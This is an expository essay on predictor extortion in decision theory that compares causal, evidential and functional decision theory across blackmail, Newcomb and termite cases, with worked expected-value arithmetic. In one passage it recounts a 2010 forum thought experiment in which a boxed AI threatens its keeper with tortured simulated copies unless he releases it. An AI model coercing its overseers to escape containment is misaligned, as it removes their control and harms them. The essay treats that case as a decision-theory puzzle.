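# Extortion by a Predictor: Is It Rational to Pay When You Are Threatened Only Because You Were Expected to Pay?

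## What is the case, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Predictor extortion is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things outside its control. A predictor is an agent that forecasts another agent's choice with known accuracy and acts on the forecast. In predictor extortion, the predictor threatens someone with a terrible harm unless they pay, and it makes the threat only because it expects them to pay. Decision theorists disagree about whether the person threatened should pay. Paying is plainly better than suffering the harm, but the predictor doesn't threaten people it expects to refuse.

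An extortionist demands $1,000 from a victim and threatens torture if the victim doesn't pay. The torture would be as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000. Carrying it out would cost the extortionist $500 in effort and risk and bring it no satisfaction. The case stipulates that the extortionist always carries out the threat if the victim refuses. Why it would spend $500 on a threat that has already failed is a question about commitment. We call the demand c, the harm H and the extortionist's cost k.

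| What happens | Victim | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Threat, and the victim refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$500 |

The dollars measure how much each party cares about an outcome, as they do in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). The demand and the harm are the same as in that paper's blackmail case. The $500 comes from the essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, in which Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and $500 of her own money, and asks for $1,000 not to press it.

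In this case, nobody else is watching and the two parties never meet again, so reputation is irrelevant and any reason for refusing has to come from the prediction alone. A real victim who pays may lose more than the sum demanded, because other people hear of it and threaten the victim too. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion essay, treats this as the strongest side effect of giving in.

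### When the threat is worth making

Let q be the probability, by the extortionist's lights, that the victim will pay. A threat brings in c with probability q and costs k with probability 1 − q. Its expected gain is therefore

qc − (1 − q)k.

Making no threat brings in nothing, so the threat is worth making only if qc is greater than (1 − q)k. Rearranged, the condition is

q > k/(c + k) = 500/1,500 = 1/3.

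If the extortionist puts the chance of payment, q, at 1/2, it expects to gain $250. If it puts q at 1/5, it expects to lose $200. "Only because it expects payment" therefore means that the extortionist puts q above 1/3 and would not have made the threat if it had put q below that.

The condition does not include H, the size of the harm. Torture helps the extortionist only because the prospect of it makes people more likely to pay, which raises q. The threshold is set by c/k, the ratio of the extortionist's possible gain to its possible loss. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* puts this ratio first among its three measures of whether extortion is feasible. In the running case the ratio is 2. If the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, the ratio would fall to 0.2, and she would have to be more than five-sixths sure that Bob would pay before threatening him. The essay's rule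 of thumb is that extortion works well only if the ratio is above 1, which means a threshold below one half. It adds that paying should cost the victim less than the further loss from refusing, and that the harm should hurt the victim more than it hurts the extortionist. The running case easily meets both conditions, because refusal costs the victim a further $999,000 and the torture is 2,000 times as bad for the victim as for the extortionist.

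The probability q must be specific to the victim. An extortionist that cannot tell people apart and knows only that half of them pay would threaten everybody, at an expected profit of $250 per person, and a disposition to refuse would protect no one. If instead 99% of its forecasts of payment and 99% of its forecasts of refusal were correct, it would expect to gain $985 from threatening someone it predicts will pay and to lose $485 from threatening someone it predicts will refuse, so it would threaten only the people it expects to pay.

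Even a skilled predictor makes mistakes, and the one that matters most to a potential victim is a threat against someone who will refuse to pay. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a refuser is threatened. It can be high even when the predictor's overall record is excellent. Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 would refuse, and an extortionist threatens all 990 payers and five of the refusers. Over 99% of the threats succeed, but f is one half. A potential victim who knows only that the predictor is "99% accurate" therefore can't tell how well a disposition to refuse would protect them from threats.

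### Act and policy

Suppose the predictor never errs. Someone who would pay is threatened and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse is not threatened and loses nothing, so it is better to be a refuser. But someone who has already been threatened would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so at that point it is better to pay. Both comparisons are arithmetically right. The puzzle is which one should guide a person who has been threatened.

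The first comparison is between policies and the second is between acts. An act is something an agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it might face; Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define it as a map from observations to actions. "Pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened" are policies that differ only in what the agent does when threatened. A perfect predictor never threatens an agent whose policy is to refuse, so the agent never has to refuse.

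Some theorists hold that an agent should choose the policy that looked best before it made its present observations, then do what that policy prescribes for what it now sees. This is called updateless reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing among whole policies, and to Wei Dai, who in 2009 built a decision theory on the idea. They argue that an agent choosing among policies can always imitate one that takes its observations as settled and picks the best act, but the reverse is not always possible. The obvious objection is that an agent facing a threat knows which situation it is in and seems to be ignoring that knowledge.

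### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard test of how to choose when facing a predictor. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor has gone and the contents are fixed. Should the agent take only box B or both boxes?

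Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Taking box A cannot change what is in box B. If p is the chance that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both, and usually leaves with only $1,000 because the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. Formally, the agent maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed. The "do" means that one sets the act to a directly, works out everything the act causes, and leaves all else as it was.

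Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it already knows. It maximises E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x), an ordinary conditional expectation. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box, because box B is then 99% likely to be full and the expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Critics object that the same reasoning seems foolish in another case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT can fairly reply that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting up. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, also call the smoking case badly confused and base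 their objection on other examples.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. A good predictor's forecast is linked to the agent's decision in the same way, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion has no such link to its decision. In the formula, E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), the agent intervenes on the output of its own procedure, given its beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and its observation x. The weak point is G, because the agent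 must work out what would follow if a fixed computation had a different result, which it logically could not have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph from observation and experiment.

EDT and FDT agree about the two boxes, but they disagree if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see both boxes full take the whole $1,001,000, because they already know that box B is full and their choice gives them no evidence to the contrary. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in box A. It treats the sight of the full box as an input to its decision procedure and asks which output on that input goes with the best outcome. An agent whose procedure takes both boxes would most likely have found box B empty.

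### Where the case comes from

The theory of threats is older than the theory of predictors. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described threats that the person making them has no wish to carry out, before or after the event, and that work only if the other side believes them. He also discussed how to defend against threats. The best defence is to do what the threat is meant to prevent before anyone makes the threat. Another is a reputation for obstinacy. Someone thought too obstinate to heed a threat may never be threatened, but "the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the threat is made". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the underlying idea in graduate school, from reviews of the founding book of game theory. The idea was that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, and he then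 saw it applied during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, models coercion as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. The table of outcomes above is similar to that game but simpler. Ellsberg noted that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually harms the threatener. He and Schelling were both thinking about diplomacy and war, where each side guesses what the other will do and neither can predict it reliably.

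Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, came closer to the present case by supposing that people cannot deceive one another. In such a world, someone who always fulfils threats would not bother to threaten someone who transparently always ignores them. In his example, one islander enslaves another with a bomb, and the slave escapes by becoming a transparent threat-ignorer. The bomber then briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit asks whether ignoring this threat is rational, or merely the product of a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Predictor extortion raises the same question, except that the threat results from a false alarm rather than a lapse of memory.

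Torture entered the discussion through stories about copies of people. In Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, since he cannot tell which of the two he is. That story has no predictor, but a case that members of an online forum argued over in 2010 does. An artificial intelligence locked in a box tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will all have lived through this same conversation, and asks how sure Dave is that he is outside the box. Much of the argument was about whether Dave might be a copy. But one participant gave the refuser's full argument, answering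 that they always press the reset button in such situations, so any machine able to simulate them would know the threat to be pointless. Another proposed ignoring all blackmail while accepting mutually beneficial trades, but admitted not knowing how to derive that rule.

Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail problem keeps the prediction but doesn't involve copies. A researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial trading agent has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus will go off unless the agent sends the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher deploys it only if she becomes quite sure that the agent will pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and has a program that will otherwise publish a secret incriminating both parties, which would cost each of them $1,000,000.

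The break-even condition shows how sure the predictor must be of payment for the threat to be worth making in these versions. With $150 million at stake for the researcher, the virus is worth deploying only if the chance of payment is above 60%. The blackmailer who risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000 must be more than 99.9% sure. The torturer in the running case risks only $500 and can rely on much rougher predictions.

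## What do the main decision theories tell the victim to do?

A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays, while one who follows FDT refuses as long as the extortionist rarely threatens refusers by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with Mechanical Blackmail, their case of the incriminating secret.

Once started, the extortionist's program will publish the secret, costing each party $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program, so she can't back out of the threat. Starting it also sends the victim a letter explaining the situation. She predicts the victim perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving the letter. The victim has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

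### Why CDT and EDT agents pay

A CDT agent holds fixed whatever its act can't cause. By the time the letter arrives, that includes the extortionist's prediction and the fact that the program is running. What remains is a choice between two losses:

E(V | do(ACT = pay), OBS = letter) = −$1,000

E(V | do(ACT = refuse), OBS = letter) = −$1,000,000.

So the CDT agent pays.

An EDT agent also pays. In Newcomb's problem, it leaves $1,000 behind because its choice is evidence about what is in a box it can't see into. In Mechanical Blackmail, it already knows that the program is running. Refusing might be evidence that the extortionist has made a mistake, but her mistake wouldn't stop the program. If the agent knows that she never errs, it gives probability zero to receiving the letter and then refusing, and an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The version of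 EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use excludes acts of probability zero, so paying is the only option left.

Both agents know they would be better off as refusers. Before any letter came, either would have paid for a way to bind itself to refuse. Defenders of CDT can accept this and still call paying rational. In a critical review of the FDT paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats it as a familiar point that being irrational is sometimes better, and his first example is blackmail.

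But a CDT agent doesn't always want to bind itself, even before the threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a variation on their virus case, the trading agent can rewrite its own code, and the researcher makes her prediction from a copy of the original code. The agent gets the chance to rewrite itself after she has made the copy but before she decides whether to release the virus. Nothing the agent does now can affect the copy, so under CDT it treats her prediction as fixed. If it is sure that she expects payment, committing to refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would give up $49 million to avoid the commitment. Yet if its original code had been the kind that commits when given such a chance, the researcher would have seen this in the copy and not released the virus.

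### Why an FDT agent refuses

An FDT agent treats the extortionist's forecast as depending on its own decision procedure, so it compares two hypothetical worlds:

- The procedure's output on reading the letter is "pay". The extortionist foresees this and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000.
- The procedure's output on reading the letter is "refuse". The extortionist foresees this and never starts the program, and the agent loses nothing.

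The agent prefers to lose nothing, so it refuses.

The FDT agent does use the letter, though it may seem to ignore it. CDT and EDT agents use an observation to rule out possibilities, so after reading the letter they discard every world in which no letter came. An FDT agent treats the letter as it treats the sight of a full box B, as an input that tells it which output it is setting. It then asks what the world would be like for each output it might give, and in some of those worlds no letter came. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the odd consequence that agents should consider that, had they acted differently, "they might have made different observations".

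In Soares and Fallenstein's interpretation, the agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it has really been threatened or exists only in the extortionist's reasoning about how it would respond to a threat, because its decision procedure gets the same input either way. In the second case, its answer determines whether the extortionist makes the threat at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in updateless reasoning. As far as they can tell, the two versions lead to different choices only in some problems with several agents, so they use the simpler one for this case.

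By its own reasoning, an FDT agent that has received the letter would not wish that it followed CDT just this once. An agent that switched to CDT whenever a letter came would pay whenever a letter came, and the extortionist would foresee that too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe FDT as stable under reflection, at least in problems where the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. The main objection to FDT is that a victim who already has the letter can no longer prevent it from coming.

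### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the FDT agent refuses for the same reason that it leaves $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where it can see that box B is full. They say this version is equivalent to a case of Parfit's. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

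Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent also sees no reason to pay, since it already knows that it is safe and paying would only tell it that it is $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves both to die. An FDT agent would pay at the cash machine, so the driver usually takes it to the city.

The last column of this table shows why the same theory can lead an agent to pay a driver $1,000 and refuse to pay an extortionist $1,000.

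| Problem | What the agent has seen | What the predictor expected | What an agent disposed to do otherwise meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | Box B is full | The agent leaves the $1,000 | An empty box B |
| Hitchhiker | The city | The agent pays the driver | Death in the desert |
| Mechanical Blackmail | The letter | The agent pays the extortionist | No letter |

The FDT agent does what the predictor expected in the box and desert cases, because an empty box and death in the desert are much worse than losing $1,000. When it receives an extortion letter, it does the opposite of what was expected and refuses to pay, because not receiving a letter is better than paying.

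Soares, in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, makes a similar point with an example in which you may have either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and the problem states that you are going to choose the bonk. You could make that statement false by taking the cookie. Whether you should depends on what happens to people who falsify it, which the problem leaves out. If they get two cookies, you should take the cookie, but if they die alone in the desert, you should take the bonk. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is in the desert version, while a victim facing a perfect predictor is in the two-cookie version, because the extortionist leaves alone anyone who would prove her wrong.

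Intuition is a poor guide to these cases. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. They suspect this is because the money in one story and death in the other are so vivid, or because cheating someone who saved your life feels wrong. Soares thinks a sense of honour leads people to the right act at the cash machine without the reasoning behind it. Extortion also provokes moral feelings, and many people would want to defy an extortionist regardless of the payoffs, so the wish to refuse isn't good evidence for FDT.

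### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

So far the extortionist has been a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that she threatens payers with probability t and refusers with probability f, the false alarm rate. Someone whose policy is to pay loses the demand c whenever she threatens them, which comes to an expected loss of tc. Someone whose policy is to refuse loses the harm H whenever she threatens them by mistake, an expected loss of fH. Refusing is the better policy when fH is less than tc, or

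f/t < c/H.

When the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, always refusing has a lower expected cost than always paying if the extortionist threatens refusers less than one thousandth as often as she threatens payers. This comparison leaves out policies of paying with some probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with t = 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.09%. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 in expectation, against $1,000 for paying, so the FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that the extortionist has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. They say the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but by their own arithmetic refusing would then cost only $110 in expectation, so the agent would still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

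The inequality also follows from Soares's method for answering the objection that real predictors are never perfect. He splits a problem into the case where the predictor reasoned accurately and the case where it didn't, asks what to do in each, and weighs the answers by the probability of each case. He argues that CDT, EDT and theories like FDT all agree on how to weigh the answers, so any real disagreement must be about the accurate case.

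Applied to Mechanical Blackmail with t = 1, the method gives a 0.09% chance that the extortionist threatens the victim whatever the victim is disposed to do, in which case a policy of paying saves $999,000, or $899.10 in expectation. There is a 99.91% chance that she threatens the victim only if the victim would pay, in which case a policy of refusing saves $1,000, or $999.10 in expectation. Refusing is better by $100 in expectation, as before. An FDT agent can admit that refusing is a disaster when the threat is a mistake, and still refuse because such mistakes are rare enough.

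Threats against refusers have to be very rare for refusal to be the better policy. Suppose a predictor gets 99% of payers and 99% of refusers right, which would be remarkable accuracy for a real extortionist. Then t is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so a policy of paying has an expected cost of $990 and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. An FDT agent should therefore pay. If the predictor is equally accurate for payers and refusers, refusing is the better policy only when that accuracy is above about 99.9%.

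In Newcomb's problem with the same stakes, the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the condition under which taking one box has the higher expected payoff, given what the choice indicates about the prediction. The predictor must be more likely to forecast two boxes for someone who takes two than for someone who takes one, by a margin greater than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that margin is 0.1 percentage points, so a predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time is accurate enough.

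The hitchhiker's case is similar. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying costs $10,990 in expectation, mostly because of the 1% chance that she leaves behind a hitchhiker who would have paid. A policy of not paying costs $990,000. In these two problems, an agent with a good policy gains $1,000,000 when the predictor is right, whereas someone who refuses extortion loses $1,000,000 when the predictor is wrong. Confidence in taking one box or paying the driver therefore doesn't justify the same confidence in refusing an extortionist, even for someone who fully accepts the reasoning behind FDT.

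### What a worse harm does to the case for refusing

Suppose the demand is still $1,000, but the torture is as bad for the victim as losing $1 billion. Then c/H is one in a million. The table gives the expected cost of a policy of refusing at various false alarm rates. A policy of paying costs $1,000 in every row, because the extortionist threatens every payer.

| False alarm rate | Refusing, H = $1,000,000 | Refusing, H = $1,000,000,000 |
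|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 9 in 10,000 | $900 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $0.10 | $100 |

At the 0.09% error rate in the example above, refusing cost $100 less than paying, but with the worse torture it costs $899,000 more. The worse the harm, the lower the error rate must be for refusing to cost less than paying.

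If the false alarm rate f is above zero, paying is the better policy whenever the harm H is greater than tc/f. With f = 0.09% and t = 1, that threshold is about $1,110,000. If f is exactly zero, refusing is better however large H is. Assuming a perfect predictor can therefore change which policy is better when the threat is torture, because it removes the only term in the comparison that contains H.

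The inequality also implies that the largest demand a victim should have a policy of paying is fH/t. With the worse torture and a false alarm rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent should pay any demand up to $900,000. A perfect predictor would get nothing from the same agent, so an extortionist can sometimes extract money from FDT agents because she makes mistakes. Whether she could profit by making mistakes on purpose is a question about commitment.

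In Mechanical Blackmail, a victim has some reason to believe that the false alarm rate is low enough, because a false alarm costs the extortionist $1,000,000 as well. The torturer loses only $500, and making the torture worse doesn't make it more careful unless the worse torture also costs it more to carry out. Its past record would have to be enormous to settle the matter. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a victim would need to know of about 3,000 refusers, none of whom it had threatened, and for a rate below one in a million, about three million.

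### A letter that payment can't affect

In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays even though paying prevents nothing. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the case as their main objection to EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (hence "XOR", or "exclusive or"): she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. The homeowner receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

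An EDT agent reasons that, given the honest letter, paying would mean she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites or keep them out. An FDT agent also refuses, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether she has termites.

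*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, goes through the possible worlds. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter when she has no termites and not when she has them. One who would refuse gets it only when she has termites. Both have termites equally often, so a policy of paying changes when letters arrive but doesn't protect the house. If the chance of termites is p, a policy of refusing costs p × $1,000,000 in expectation, and a policy of paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more.

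The correspondent suggests that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best once the letter has come. Soares disagrees and says that whoever pays is "just burning $1000", whatever they have learned. He thinks the homeowner should compare all the outcomes for someone who would pay with all the outcomes for someone who would refuse, rather than reason from the fact that she is holding the letter.

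The original version by Soares and Fallenstein involves far larger sums. A trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends it a message asking for $100 million. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $600,000, all from the scandal. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, because the researcher can send the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

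Making the predictor fallible doesn't rescue EDT. Soares suggests in the MIRI exchange that the problem may survive even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, as long as termites cost enough more than the payment. The arithmetic supports him. If the homeowner thought termites were as likely as not before the letter came, paying lowers her estimate of the chance of termites from 51% to 49%, which she values at $20,000. Appealing to self-knowledge, as defenders do in the smoking case, doesn't help either, because an EDT agent who knows her own mind perfectly still learns something about the termites from her choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that XOR blackmail supports the old charge that EDT leads people to seek good news about the world instead of improving it.

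Isaacs and Levinstein prefer a case of their own with no outside predictor. John's captors toss a coin, and he will be tortured if it lands tails. A light in his cell flashes twice, and his captors wipe his memory in between. Each flash is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red regardless of the coin. Paying makes the red light he is looking at weaker evidence of torture, since it might be the rigged one, so an EDT agent pays even though paying doesn't affect whether he is tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this result depends on a disputed view of what John should believe when he doesn't know which flash he is seeing, a weakness that XOR blackmail doesn't have.

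Despite its name, XOR blackmail involves no threat. The predictor didn't put the termites there and won't do anything to a homeowner who refuses. Yudkowsky objects to the name for this reason in the entry *Termite dilemma*. He adds that the letter gives people who follow CDT or FDT a valuable free warning, since they receive it only if they have termites. Refusing is the better policy for any level of accuracy and any cost of termites, because refusers face no risk that payers avoid. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger than in Mechanical Blackmail, where a refuser may suffer the harm because of a false alarm.

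### A letter that everyone gets

A variant called "more active termite blackmail" has the opposite result. Once a year, the predictor forecasts whether each homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving its letter. It leaves the house alone if it expects payment and puts termites in if it expects refusal. It then sends every homeowner the letter, which explains what it has done.

A CDT agent refuses because the termites are either in the house already or not, and paying can't change that. The predictor foresees the refusal, and the agent gets termites every year. An EDT agent pays because paying is good evidence that the house is sound. An FDT agent also pays, because the predictor's forecast, and so the state of the house, depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. If the forecasts are accurate, a policy of paying costs $1,000 a year, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000.

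An FDT agent agrees with CDT about one termite letter and with EDT about the other because of what the two policies cost. The table's costs for XOR blackmail are based on an even chance of termites.

| Problem, with a perfect predictor | Cost of a policy of paying | Cost of a policy of refusing | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $0 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
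| XOR blackmail | $500,500 | $500,000 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Letters to everyone | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

An FDT agent has no general objection to giving in. It refuses in Mechanical Blackmail because the extortionist targets people who would pay, so being disposed to refuse prevents the letter. If the predictor writes to everyone, refusers get the letter too. In the inequality, t and f are then both 1, so f/t is 1, and refusing would be better only if the demand were greater than the harm.

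This verdict assumes that the predictor would go on sending letters even if nobody paid. It can change if an extortionist threatens everyone for money. A lone victim still does better to pay, because a disposition to refuse wouldn't prevent the threat. But with the torturer's stakes, the extortionist makes a profit only while more than a third of its victims pay. If enough victims reason alike, so that they all pay or all refuse, a shared policy of refusing would make the threats unprofitable, and an FDT agent who knew this would have a reason to refuse.

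## Can refusing be rational once the threat has been made?

This question matters only if the extortionist makes mistakes, since a perfect predictor never threatens a refuser. Suppose the torturer has a false alarm rate of 0.09%, low enough for refusing to be the better policy, and has threatened a refuser by mistake. Nobody will hear what the refuser does, and the refuser will never meet another extortionist. Anyone who thinks the refuser should still refuse has to explain why, since refusing now costs $999,000 more than paying and brings no benefit.

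### A demand for one dollar

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that no such explanation works. In his example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmailing him. If he exposes the blackmail, his secret comes out too, and both of them suffer. He would rather pay, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to threaten him. If she knew that he would expose her regardless of the harm to himself, she would leave him alone. Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off if he were that kind of person, but denies that this would make exposing her rational.

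Schwarz then lowers the blackmailer's demand to a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. He calls it insane to refuse. Under FDT, the victim refuses because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such threats, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already received one. For that person, he says, not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can end up in this position. He also stipulates that the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to future blackmailers.

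A low price also weakens the case for refusing under FDT. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, an FDT agent refuses to hand over $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. In the comments below his review, Schwarz accepts that an FDT agent may pay the dollar, depending on how reliable the blackmailer is. His objection requires only that the agent would refuse at some level of reliability, and such a level exists for any demand above zero. But for a $1 demand, that level is far beyond what any human blackmailer could achieve, and few people can have trustworthy intuitions about a predictor that errs once in ten million cases.

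Defenders of FDT reply with a calculation. Let the victim's payoff be 0 without a threat, −1 for paying and −9 for refusing, and let the blackmailer predict correctly with probability p. She threatens a payer with probability p, so a policy of paying is worth −p. She threatens a refuser with probability 1 − p, so a policy of refusing is worth −9(1 − p). Refusing is the better policy when 9(1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 0.9. If p is 0.95, the payoffs are:

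| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of the policy, before any threat | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Payoff of the act, after the threat | −1 | −9 |

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Schwarz can accept both rows and say that a threatened victim is choosing between the payoffs in the lower one. The reply gives no reason why the victim should still decide by the upper row. Some defenders dismiss the lower row because, they say, nobody ever blackmails an FDT agent, but that is true only if the blackmailer is infallible, and Schwarz has excluded that case.

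Another reply uses Soares and Fallenstein's idea that the victim can't tell whether they are real or exist only in the extortionist's reasoning. On this view, a victim who is about to refuse is probably the imagined one, so refusing does them no harm. Schwarz objects that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The reply has some force if the extortionist predicts people by running conscious simulations of them. If it predicts them from their letters and bank records, there is no imagined victim wondering whether to pay.

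Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 case from neutral premises.

### Guaranteed payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) supports Schwarz's judgement with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. The victim in the running case meets these conditions because the torturer always carries out its threat, so under this principle they should pay.

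MacAskill describes a case called Bomb to show how much an FDT agent would give up by violating the principle. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She explained all this in a note, and her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will predict its behaviour again. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death.

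Bomb has the same structure as predictor extortion. Taking the right box corresponds to paying, and the predictor sets up the harm only for those she expects to pay. An FDT agent takes the left box unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, according to the formula for comparing policies.

One might object that no one is ever completely certain of anything, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle could be written for near certainty. A more serious objection is that the principle assumes what is in dispute. Supporters of FDT think an agent should judge an act by the expected payoff of the policy it belongs to, calculated before the agent saw the bomb. By that standard, an agent who takes the right box fails to maximise expected payoff.

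They also point out that following Guaranteed Payoffs can be expensive. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. The agent can refuse to pay if it loses, but the predictor pays winners only if it expects that they would have paid after losing. Once the agent has lost, refusing is certain to leave it $1 better off, so an agent that follows the principle always refuses. The predictor expects this and never pays the agent when it wins. An agent that paid after losing would earn 50 cents per bet on average. Guaranteed Payoffs is therefore a bad policy for some bets, but MacAskill and Schwarz can accept that and still say that paying after a loss is a mistake.

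MacAskill thinks the two sides disagree because they are evaluating different things. One can evaluate acts, dispositions, rules or decision procedures, and the best disposition need not produce the best act. A theory can also evaluate acts indirectly. Rule consequentialists, for instance, judge a set of rules by its consequences and an act by whether it follows the best rules, so they accept that the right act may have worse consequences than another. Refusing after a false alarm is right only if one judges acts indirectly, and MacAskill finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to do so.

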